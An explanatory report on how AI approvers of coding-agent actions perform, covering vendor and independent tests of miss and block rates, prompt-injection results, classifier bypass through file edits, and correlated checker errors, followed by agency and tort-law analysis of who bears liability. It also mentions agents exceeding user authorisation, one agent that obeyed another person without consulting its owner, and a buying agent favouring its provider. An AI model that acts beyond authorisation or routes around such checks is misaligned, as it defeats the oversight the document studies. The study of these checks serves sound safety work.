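OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested their own approvers. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted, through unintended data transfers, weakened security or irreversible operations. They also tested it on synthetic prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The reviewer refused 99.3% of injections that attempted to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% across all attack categories, which include destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and its researchers often agreed.

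OpenAI separately reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that its employees had approved themselves. This is mainly evidence that the reviewer seldom interrupts people unnecessarily. If employees approved some harmful requests out of habit, a reviewer that also approved them would score well.

In Anthropic's first figures for Claude Code, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic could have chosen a stricter approver. The classifier's fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a second stage nearly eliminated the false blocks but increased the misses.

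In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

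The later study with 1,053 testers compared the classifier with people who were much less careful. The classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89%, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may account for some of the gap.

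Anthropic brought in outside firms for two further tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of them. The miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen, but the classifier also improved on a set Apollo had kept back. In that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

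The other firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model it tested. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Codex's Auto-review. These results are a poor measure of the approvers, because even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That left the classifier almost no otherwise successful attacks to block. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded that he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

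### What outside researchers found

The first independent test of auto mode produced a far worse figure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers built AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete old files or delete branches of code. The user's goal was clear, but the request did not fully specify which items the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable.

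Part of the problem was that many actions never went to the classifier, which does not review most edits inside the working folder. When the expected command was unavailable, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing a file, and 36.8% of all actions were done this way. Among the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

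Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a news report on the test, says that Claude Code blocked 27 of 142 unauthorised actions (19%) and 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). By the standard set out above, it was not a real check on these tasks, because it was no more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one. The report's counts also imply that 51 of the 115 unauthorised actions it missed were file edits that bypassed the classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

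*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 128 requests to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. The results count only actions that went to each product's checker. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. None of the three was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one, although the samples were small.

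Yang and colleagues then looked for the reason. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of work tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only that user's files, but the request did not mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the checker approved the deletion. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke rules that, like this one, appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

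The researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, without running them. Misses fell sharply, and so did false blocks:

| Checker | Missed before | Missed after | Blocked wrongly before | Blocked wrongly after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the first results because the checkers judged the actions again, and their decisions vary. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules stated, they proposed nothing out of scope in any of the 384 runs. These rules were complete because they came from the answer key, but a real user's instructions might be incomplete.

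Using a stronger model as the checker did not have the same effect. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model gave no verdict whenever it had to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code blocked 134 with the stronger checker, up from 23.

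Some errors remained even when the rules were clear. For example, a checker that is given a job's number but not the results of the agent's earlier queries cannot determine whose job it is. When the researchers ran the same test procedure with nine models, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations with the rules alone and 4% when they also had the query results. Codex's reviewer sometimes identified that the user had not authorised an action but approved it anyway because the likely damage seemed small, including in 16 of 30 cases that it rated as medium risk.

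### Why the results differ

These tests measured different abilities. Anthropic's testers and classifier faced clearly dangerous commands. The AmPermBench actions were often routine commands applied to the wrong person's files or jobs, and the checker usually had no information that would have shown the mistake. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, and do not regard the figures as contradictory. They also counted actions that bypassed the classifier.

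| Approver | Source | Harmful or unauthorised actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at permission prompts | Anthropic | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 86% |
| Claude Code classifier | Anthropic | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Claude Code classifier, early version | Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Codex reviewer | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
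| Claude Code, including bypassed actions | Ji and colleagues | 142 actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Codex reviewer | Yang and colleagues | 84 actions after ambiguous requests | 93% |
| Codex reviewer, rules stated | Yang and colleagues | The same 84 actions | 20–26% |

The companies chose their own test cases and had a commercial interest in the results. The outside researchers had no such interest, but they picked deliberately difficult requests, so their figures do not estimate how often approvers fail in ordinary use. For the hospital, the relevant figure depends on the error. A tenfold overdose might resemble Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands if the checking agent knows the drug's safe range. If the dose is dangerous only because of the patient's kidney function, and the agent cannot see the chart, the outside tests are a better guide.

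Who is responsible when a checking agent misses a problem depends partly on what information the agent had. If the hospital never told it about a restriction, the failure lies largely with whoever should have done so. If the agent had the rule and the patient's data and still approved the order, the fault is more likely in the product.

### Whether two checkers make the same mistakes

When two approvers tend to make mistakes on the same cases, these correlated errors can remove most of the benefit of adding the second approver. If each misses 10% of harmful proposals and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. But if the second approver misses half of the proposals the first one missed, 5% will get through.

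Anthropic's study makes it possible to measure this for people and a classifier, since both judged the same commands. The company reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
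| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of all the commands. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16. They caught 6, or 5%. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both.

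Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, the total would have been about 953, or 90.5%. The human reviewer would have added little in either case, mainly because people caught so few commands. The testers also did not know what the classifier had decided. If they had reviewed only commands it had already passed, they might have relaxed, as the circuit-board inspectors did, and caught even fewer.

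Language models have correlated errors too. In the older *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), there were 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Even if each model were wrong 70% of the time, they would all fail on only about one question in 500,000 if their errors were independent. On one of the 160, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they have the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. Two related models from Meta gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so replacing both checkers with better models may reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones overlap more.

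These studies used tasks such as multiple-choice questions, where two models can give different wrong answers. An approver reviewing a harmful action can make only one mistake, which is to approve it, so the hospital would need to know how often its second checker fails on the cases that the first one missed. The findings are a reason to prefer a checker from a different developer, but they don't show how much protection it would add. A checker from a different developer also wouldn't help if both checkers lacked the patient's chart.

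### AI reviewers and code from the same product

AI systems already review AI-written code on a large scale. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had written on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI reviewed at least 248,641 of them. The reviewer was the same product that had written the code in 208,145 cases and a different product in 45,269, and some changes received both kinds of review. Of the AI-reviewed changes that GitHub's Copilot wrote, Copilot itself reviewed 95.7%.

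Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code left 58–65% more comments on average when reviewing their own code, so the study does not show that products are lenient towards their own work. The differences were small by standard statistical measures and came mostly from a minority of changes with very many comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not measure whether the comments were correct or whether the reviewers missed faults. A product could leave many comments about style and still miss a security flaw it had introduced. Two products may also run on the same underlying model, so a review by a different product is not necessarily independent.

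A record that lists an AI author, an AI reviewer and a human participant may still contain no independent check. According to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost? (2026)*, many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that takes place. When people are involved, they are often directing the agent rather than independently examining its code.

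### Running a seeded test

The hospital could test its checking agent by taking real prescriptions and changing one detail in each, such as the dose, the patient or a recorded allergy. Each altered order should be paired with a harmless one, for example a 50 mg order for a drug where that dose is normal. This would show how often the agent blocks safe orders as well as how often it misses errors, and whether it refuses any order with a large number.

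The hospital should send the orders through the whole system, with the dispensing cabinet disconnected. Testing the checking agent alone would miss any orders that normally bypass it, as the file edits did in AmPermBench. The hospital should also run the test both with and without its dosing rules in the agent's instructions. If the misses disappear when the rules are present, the agent can apply the rules and the hospital had failed to supply them. The hospital should separately count cases where the agent gives no verdict, because otherwise a checker that has stopped working may look like a cautious one.

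The test should be run more than once, because the same approver can judge the same action differently each time. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs. The developer should not see the test cases in advance, since it could adjust the product to pass them. If a pharmacist also checks the orders, some of the seeded orders should arrive late in a shift, and the hospital should record how many of the agent's misses the pharmacist catches.

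After an injury, an investigator can use the same method on the version of the agent that was running at the time, with the same instructions and access to information. Suppose the investigator submits 100 orders similar to the one that hurt the patient. If the agent refuses 95, the hospital had a working check that failed on this occasion. If it refuses only five, the hospital was relying on a check that rarely caught this kind of error, and it would have to explain why it had not found that out before connecting the agent to the cabinet.

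## Whose act it was under agency law

Agency law determines when one person's act legally counts as another's. It applies most directly to contracts, so suppose the hospital also uses AI to buy supplies. It needs 400 boxes of surgical gloves at $15 each, but its purchasing system, the proposer, prepares an order for 4,000 boxes costing $60,000. Under the hospital's written rules, the approver, a second AI system, may release orders up to $50,000, and the purchasing director must sign anything larger. Nobody built that limit into the software. The approver passes the order, the software sends it, and the supplier ships the gloves. The proposer also had an email in which the supplier said it never takes gloves back, but the approver received only the item, the price and the quantity.

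The hospital would like to argue that it never agreed to buy 4,000 boxes. Whether it can do so depends first on the two systems' legal status.

### Why software is not a legal agent

"Agent" has a narrower meaning in law than in computing. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, defines agency as a relationship in which one person or organisation, the agent, undertakes by mutual consent to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The usual reference for the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Its definition, reproduced in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), also makes the relationship fiduciary, which means the agent must act loyally for the principal's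 benefit.

Only a human being, an organisation with legal capacity or a government body can be a principal or an agent, so software cannot be either. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a comment in the Restatement: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that the human rules fit software badly because a program cannot consent to a relationship and is not deterred from misbehaving by lawsuits and lost pay, as a human agent is.

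The glove order is therefore the hospital's own order, much as if someone had sent it by fax. The approval does not change this or add another party to the contract, because the approver is also the hospital's tool.

Some scholars dispute the Restatement's position. Kolt notes that the Restatement's phrase "at present" allows for a different rule as technology changes, and cites Matthew Scherer's argument that agents are already expected under agency law to use discretion and sometimes to disobey. A possible compromise is to apply more of agency law as a system becomes more autonomous. Still, Kolt says the apparent consensus is that AI systems cannot legally be agents.

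In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected a version of the opposite view. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood it to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

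The decision is limited as a precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings do not bind other courts, and rested on negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving someone false information) rather than agency law. No second system had approved the chatbot's answer, but the reasoning would apply equally if one had, since the approver would also have been part of the airline's website.

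### Authority

If a human buyer had placed the glove order, the next question would be whether the buyer had authority to place it. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* reproduces the Restatement's fuller rule, which extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives".

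Desai and Riedl illustrate this implied authority with an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. Since the employer gave no other instructions, the choice was probably authorised. In *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), a similar assistant has a $100 limit and spends $150. If this exceeds the assistant's authority, the assistant owes the extra $50.

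When one person re-authorises another's action under agency law, the approver can supply authority that the proposer lacks, but only as much as the approver holds. A supervisor with a $50,000 limit can authorise a junior buyer's $30,000 order but not one for $60,000.

The comparison is weaker for software, because an AI approver has no authority of its own and no reasonable beliefs for a court to examine. Its approval is better understood as a condition in the hospital's standing permission, which agreed in advance to any order under $50,000 that the approver passes. A $30,000 order would meet that condition, so the hospital authorised it even if nobody there knew about it. The $60,000 order does not meet it, but the hospital cannot collect the difference from a program, so it must bear the loss itself or find a person or company that owes it compensation.

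The supplier may not need to prove actual authority, because apparent authority can also bind a principal. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. A junior buyer cannot create it by telling the supplier, "My manager approved this." But if the hospital has told its suppliers that any order with an approval code is final, a supplier that does not know about the $50,000 limit can rely on the code.

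When software places the order, the supplier's position is arguably even stronger. The statement that the order was approved comes from the hospital's own system, so it is hard to separate what the proposer claimed from what the hospital communicated. An approval step meant to protect the hospital may therefore help the supplier hold it to a mistaken order. The hospital's best reply would be that the supplier's belief that the order was authorized was unreasonable, for example because the hospital had ordered 400 boxes every month for years.

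Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority, because it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the actual authority continues. If a hospital withdraws a human buyer's authority but does not tell suppliers, it may still have to honour the buyer's later orders. By analogy, a hospital that changes what its approver may release should tell the suppliers who rely on the approval code.

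### Whether an AI approval can ratify anything

Ratification makes a principal responsible for something another person has already done. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) gives the § 4.01 definition as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as if an agent had done it with actual authority. An approval that comes before the order goes out therefore at most authorises the purchase in advance, rather than ratifying it.

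The hospital could ratify the purchase later, for instance when it reviews the purchase, pays the invoice or uses the gloves. But under § 4.06, a person who ratifies without knowing the material facts, and doesn't realize they are missing them, is not bound. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, similarly requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. Consent must also identify the conduct it covers, so an instruction to accept whatever the proposer bought overnight would probably be too open-ended.

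An AI approval cannot meet these requirements on its own. The program is not a person who can take on an obligation, and its output is not the hospital's conscious decision about the order. Some approvals, such as the automatic plan approvals in Claude Code's agent teams, involve no examination, so a log entry recording one would be very weak evidence that anyone had knowingly accepted the plan.

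A person at the hospital could still ratify the order. If the purchasing director learns the quantity, the price and the no-returns policy, and then tells the wards to use the gloves, the hospital has accepted the purchase. If accounting software pays the invoice before anyone has looked at it, the payment alone is poor evidence of ratification. The supplier might argue that the hospital knew it was paying without checking and so accepted the risk of missing something. That argument would have some force, because § 4.06 protects only people who do not realise that they lack information. But knowing that software makes mistakes in general is not the same as deciding to accept this order without knowing its terms.

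The American Law Institute's account of the Ninth Circuit case shows how strictly a court can apply these limits. A marketing firm called AC Referral sent an unlawful text-message advertisement, and the recipient sued three lenders and two other marketing companies, arguing that they had ratified it. Four of the five had no agency relationship with AC Referral, and AC Referral had not claimed to act for them, so they had nothing to ratify. The fifth had an agency relationship but did not know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

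A deployer can therefore avoid ratifying its systems' acts by not knowing about them. It can still be liable for acts it authorised in advance, or for negligence in how it set up the check.

### When the proposer knew something the approver did not

Under § 5.03 of the Restatement, the law imputes an agent's knowledge of a fact to the principal, meaning it treats the principal as knowing the fact, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. A company therefore usually cannot avoid being treated as knowing a fact by keeping its employees from talking to one another. The American Law Institute describes an Eleventh Circuit decision that applied this rule to hold homeowners to a manufacturer's purchase terms, which were printed on packages of shingles their roofers had opened.

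If a human buyer at the hospital had read the supplier's email, the hospital would be in the same position as those homeowners. In the hospital's dealings with the supplier, the buyer's knowledge of the no-returns policy would count as the hospital's, even if the supervisor who approved the order had never seen the policy.

Section 5.03 does not strictly apply to AI systems, because the proposer is not legally an agent, but the result is probably the same. The supplier sent its email to an address that the hospital uses for purchasing, and it should not matter whether a person or a program opened it. Otherwise, a company could avoid notice of unwelcome terms by having software read its mail.

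Deciding what a program knows is harder when the fact does not come from a message. A model may have absorbed it in training, or a tool may have returned it in a long file that had no visible effect on the proposal. Kolt observes that finding out what an AI system "knows" is an open scientific question. A more workable test might be what information the deployer's systems had received and what a reasonable company would have done with it.

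So a deployer whose approver sees only part of the record would still have no legal excuse for ignoring a fact that its proposer had found. This would apply to Claude Code, whose classifier is not shown tool results, even though withholding them may be a good security measure. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, an approver that never saw the email would deserve little blame for overlooking the policy, but the hospital would still have to honour it.

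But imputed knowledge should not be enough for ratification. If it were, a buyer who exceeded their authority would always supply the knowledge needed to ratify the purchase, and the principal's own lack of it would never matter.

### Systems run by companies that never dealt with each other

When the hospital runs both systems, the approver is not the proposer's subagent, even by analogy. Under § 3.15, a subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of the agent's work, and the agent answers to the principal for what the subagent does. In the glove case, the hospital installed both systems, so they are more like two employees of one company, neither of whom has to answer for the other.

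The rule matters more when companies run the systems. Suppose that the hospital hires a buying service, which uses its own AI to propose orders, and that a screening company's AI approves them. The hospital and the screening company have never dealt with each other. Their legal relationship depends on who brought in the screening company:

| Who engaged the screening company | Its likely position | Who answers to the hospital for its conduct under agency law |
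|---|---|---|
| The buying service, with the hospital's permission to appoint others | Subagent | The buying service, and the screening company for its own breaches |
| The buying service, for a standard product that neither it nor the hospital controls | Independent service provider | Nobody, though the buying service still answers for its own work |
| The supplier | The supplier's agent or service provider | Nobody |

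An agent can appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. According to Kolt, this normally requires a reasonable belief that the principal consents, or an emergency in which the agent cannot reach the principal. If the screening company is a subagent, it owes duties directly to the hospital even though the two have never been in contact. But it is often unclear whether a company is a subagent or a service provider. A company that sells the same automated check to thousands of customers on its own terms may not be under anyone's control in the sense agency law requires.

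If the supplier hired the screening company, the screening company's approval does little to connect the hospital to the order. The screening company does not act for the hospital, so it cannot ratify the purchase on the hospital's behalf. It also does not adopt the purchase as its own, because the buying service never claimed to be buying for the screening company. The hospital is treated as knowing what the buying service knows, and the supplier is treated as knowing what the screening company learns in its work as the supplier's agent.

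The hospital could still become responsible for the impression the approval creates. Under § 2.05, a person can be liable to someone who justifiably relies on the belief that a transaction is on that person's account, if the person carelessly caused the belief or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. If the hospital discovers that suppliers treat the screening company's approval as the hospital's consent, it should tell them they are mistaken.

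The supplier also needs to know who is buying. According to Desai and Riedl, if the buying service has authority and names the hospital, the contract is between the hospital and the supplier. If the service says it has a client but doesn't name it, or doesn't mention a client at all, the service also becomes a party to the contract. Requiring the proposer to name its principal in every order would therefore make it much easier to tell who owes the money.

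A separate company may also have divided loyalties. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for under $500, and an AI system finds it at $425 but buys it at $450 because the system's provider has a deal with the seller. An approver paid by the supplier could have the same problem. A company that acts as agent for both sides must tell both, but a user who sees only "approved" will not learn that the approver's operator had a financial reason to approve.

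### An agent's own liability and *Mobley v. Workday*

Under § 7.01, a human agent who commits a tort, a civil wrong such as fraud or negligence, is personally liable to the person harmed, even if the principal authorised the act. If a human buyer lied to the supplier about the hospital's finances, the supplier could sue the buyer and possibly the hospital.

If software replaces the buyer, the supplier loses one of those defendants, because it cannot collect damages from a program. It has to seek them from the hospital or another company. Adding an AI approver does not give the supplier another defendant, but adding a company that runs one might, because a company can be an agent and can be liable for its own wrongs. Tort law determines whether that company was negligent.

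The best-known American case on whether an AI vendor can be an agent is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in the Northern District of California. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that its tools discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they had delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

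In May 2025, the judge preliminarily certified the age-discrimination claim as a collective action, which allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

The alleged agent in *Mobley* is Workday itself, not its software, so the case is consistent with the Restatement's view of computer programs. The case also depends on federal discrimination statutes that extend an employer's duties to its agents, and would not automatically make a screening company liable for a bad glove order. It does suggest that a company selling a decision-making tool may have trouble claiming that it only supplies software when its customers have delegated part of their decision to it. An approver that can stop an order performs a similar function to a screening tool that can reject an applicant.

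### How far agency law can help

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems, not as a set of rules that courts should apply directly to AI. If courts did apply it directly, a company might try to reduce its liability by supervising its AI less, because a principal's liability for an agent's torts depends partly on control. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the glove case, this points mainly to the hospital, which knew about the $50,000 limit and could have built it into the software.

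Kolt finds § 7.05 more useful. It makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt is less sure about limiting liability to foreseeable harm when AI behaves so unpredictably. Kolt thinks using a second AI system to monitor the first is promising but potentially dangerous. The second system has the same kinds of weaknesses as the first, and its failures could do more damage because people had come to trust the combination.

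Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because they expect engineering to constrain AI systems in some of the ways that penalties constrain people. An AI system can buy something only if the seller's software accepts the order, so the supplier's ordering interface could require the name of the principal and proof that the director had approved any purchase over $50,000. They also think designers can require software to report information to its user and leave it little room to disobey.

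In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues doubt that such reporting is reliable. They cite an AI agent that recognised it should consult its owner about another person's request, then complied without doing so. This is a good reason not to depend on the proposer to report its own overspending, but it does not undermine a limit that the supplier's software enforces from outside.

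Cheong and colleagues raise three broader objections. Developers, hosting companies, deployers and users all influence an AI system, so there is no clear pair of principal and agent. The system cannot reliably fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. And it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose if it fails. They conclude that none of the companies involved fits the legal role of agent on its own. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a related paper, offers a simpler solution, in which the company providing the service is the user's agent and takes full responsibility for what its AI does. It rejects treating the AI as that company's subagent, because a subagent must be able to compensate the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's.

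Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, also acknowledge that AI systems cannot genuinely agree to act for someone, but they still find the principal's duties useful. They would treat a person's careless choice of an unsuitable AI system as negligent selection. If that system then chooses other AI systems to help it, the person's failure is more likely to be negligent supervision. So if the hospital let its proposer choose its own approver, the hospital would have selected only one of the two systems, but it would still have had a duty to supervise how the proposer obtained approvals.

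Gabison and Xian also discuss the case for holding AI providers strictly liable, which is that users may be unable to find or fix defects. Providers object that they cannot predict how customers will use their products. Gabison and Xian therefore want courts and legislators to settle the basic liabilities first, so that providers and users can divide the risk by contract.

Most of these objections concern whether an AI system can be an agent. They do much less to weaken the rule that its acts are attributed to whoever uses it, because that rule does not require the software to be loyal, to consent or to fear punishment. It is harder to decide who counts as the user. The hospital clearly uses a purchasing system that it configures and runs. If a developer hosts the approver, writes its default policy and can change its behaviour overnight, the hospital and the developer may each plausibly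 argue that the other was in control.

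## Who was at fault under tort law

Agency law can decide who has to pay for the gloves, but it does little to help the patient who received 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg. Compensation for that injury is a matter of tort law, usually negligence. To win, the patient must show that a defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused the injury.

Software cannot be sued, so the likely defendants are the hospital and the two developers. Each may have been careless. The ordering agent's developer may have released a product that misplaces decimal points. The checking agent's developer may have sold a product that lacks information on the drug's safe range. The hospital may have connected that product to the cabinet without measuring how often it catches errors.

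Causation has two parts in law. The first, cause in fact, uses the but-for test, which both the proposal and the approval pass. The second, proximate cause, limits liability to harms closely enough related to the carelessness. The ordering agent's developer can argue against proximate cause that its product only made a suggestion and another company's product approved it.

### Whether a later approval frees the earlier wrongdoer

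An intervening cause is something that happens between the careless act and the harm. If it is enough to end the earlier party's liability, lawyers traditionally call it a superseding cause. When an independent act also helped to cause the harm, Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits the earlier party's liability to harms that come from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". A court therefore asks what danger made the conduct careless and whether that danger hurt the patient. Open Casebook notes that this Restatement drops the word "superseding" but reaches much the same results as the previous one.

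Under this test, the checker's failure does not relieve the ordering agent's developer of liability. Releasing a product that multiplies doses by ten is careless because a wrong dose might reach a patient, which happens only when whoever checks the dose misses the error. The checker's failure is therefore part of the risk that made the release careless.

In *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company, LLC*, Justice Hood (2023) applied a similar test to much more extreme facts. A drunk passenger attacked a Denver cab driver, and a bystander, Jose Garcia, tried to help. The passenger beat Garcia, stole the cab and ran him over with it. The cab company had not installed a partition or interior cameras. A jury awarded Garcia $1,605,000 and assigned 45% of the fault to the company and 55% to the passenger. An appeals court held that the theft of the cab and its use as a weapon freed the company from liability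 for the injuries they caused, but the Colorado Supreme Court reinstated the verdict. Under its rule, a company can be liable without foreseeing the exact injury or how it will happen, and another person's crime does not free the company from liability if the crime was reasonably foreseeable.

Hood also cites a Colorado decision under which an intervening cause must be fully independent of the original negligence and not set in motion by it. An approval can hardly meet that standard, because it responds to the proposal.

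The exception is for events that a careful company would have had no reason to consider. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, give the example of a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. The engineer of an approaching train has time to stop but deliberately runs the car over. Under § 34, the carmaker is not liable for the death, because nobody would call a car's design careless for failing to protect against train drivers who kill on purpose. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a pharmacist who recognises the overdose and dispenses it in order to kill the patient. An AI checker that simply misses a mistake is not comparable to either case.

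Goldberg and Zipursky think § 34 overstates the law and describes what its drafters wanted courts to do, because courts often refuse to hold one party liable for merely making it easier for another to do wrong. An Illinois court, for example, rejected a claim against the cosigner of a car loan, even assuming the cosigner knew the driver was prone to careless driving. A federal appeals court dismissed a case against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bombing. But the ordering agent's developer did more than give somebody else an opportunity, because its product supplied the 50 mg figure. The objection would be more useful to the company that made the dispensing cabinet.

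### When a judge or prosecutor approved the action

Courts have more experience with human approvals. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a Rhode Island state trooper concluded from two wiretapped phone calls that James and Louisa Briggs had been involved with marijuana at parties. He applied for arrest warrants, and a judge approved them. The police arrested the couple at home and local newspapers reported it, but a grand jury did not indict them. They sued the trooper for violating their constitutional rights.

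The trial court ruled for the trooper, mainly because it thought the judge's decision had broken the causal chain between the application and the arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. It interpreted the civil rights statute in light of ordinary tort law, which makes people responsible for the natural consequences of their actions. An arrest is a natural consequence of applying for an arrest warrant.

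The trooper also argued that he was entitled to rely on the judge's opinion that the evidence was sufficient. The Court instead asked whether a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that it was insufficient. If competent officers could disagree and the judge made an understandable mistake, the officer is not liable. If no competent officer would have applied, the officer cannot excuse himself by "pointing to the greater incompetence of the magistrate". The Court reasoned that busy judges sometimes approve applications they should refuse, so officers must take care before they apply. It did not decide whether this trooper had been unreasonable, and sent that question back to the lower courts.

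Justice Powell agreed that the trooper had no absolute immunity but thought the Court gave the judge's decision too little weight. Powell argued that the job of the police is to gather information and the judge's is to evaluate it. He added that an officer who fears personal liability might keep doubtful evidence to himself instead of submitting it to a judge, who is better qualified to assess it.

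The U.S. Supreme Court gave more weight to prior approvals in *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012). A man with gang ties had fired a sawed-off shotgun at his girlfriend's car. Detective Curt Messerschmidt prepared a warrant to search the home of the man's former foster mother for all firearms and evidence of gang membership. A sergeant, a lieutenant and a deputy district attorney reviewed the application before a magistrate approved it. The residents sued, arguing that the police had no grounds for such a broad search.

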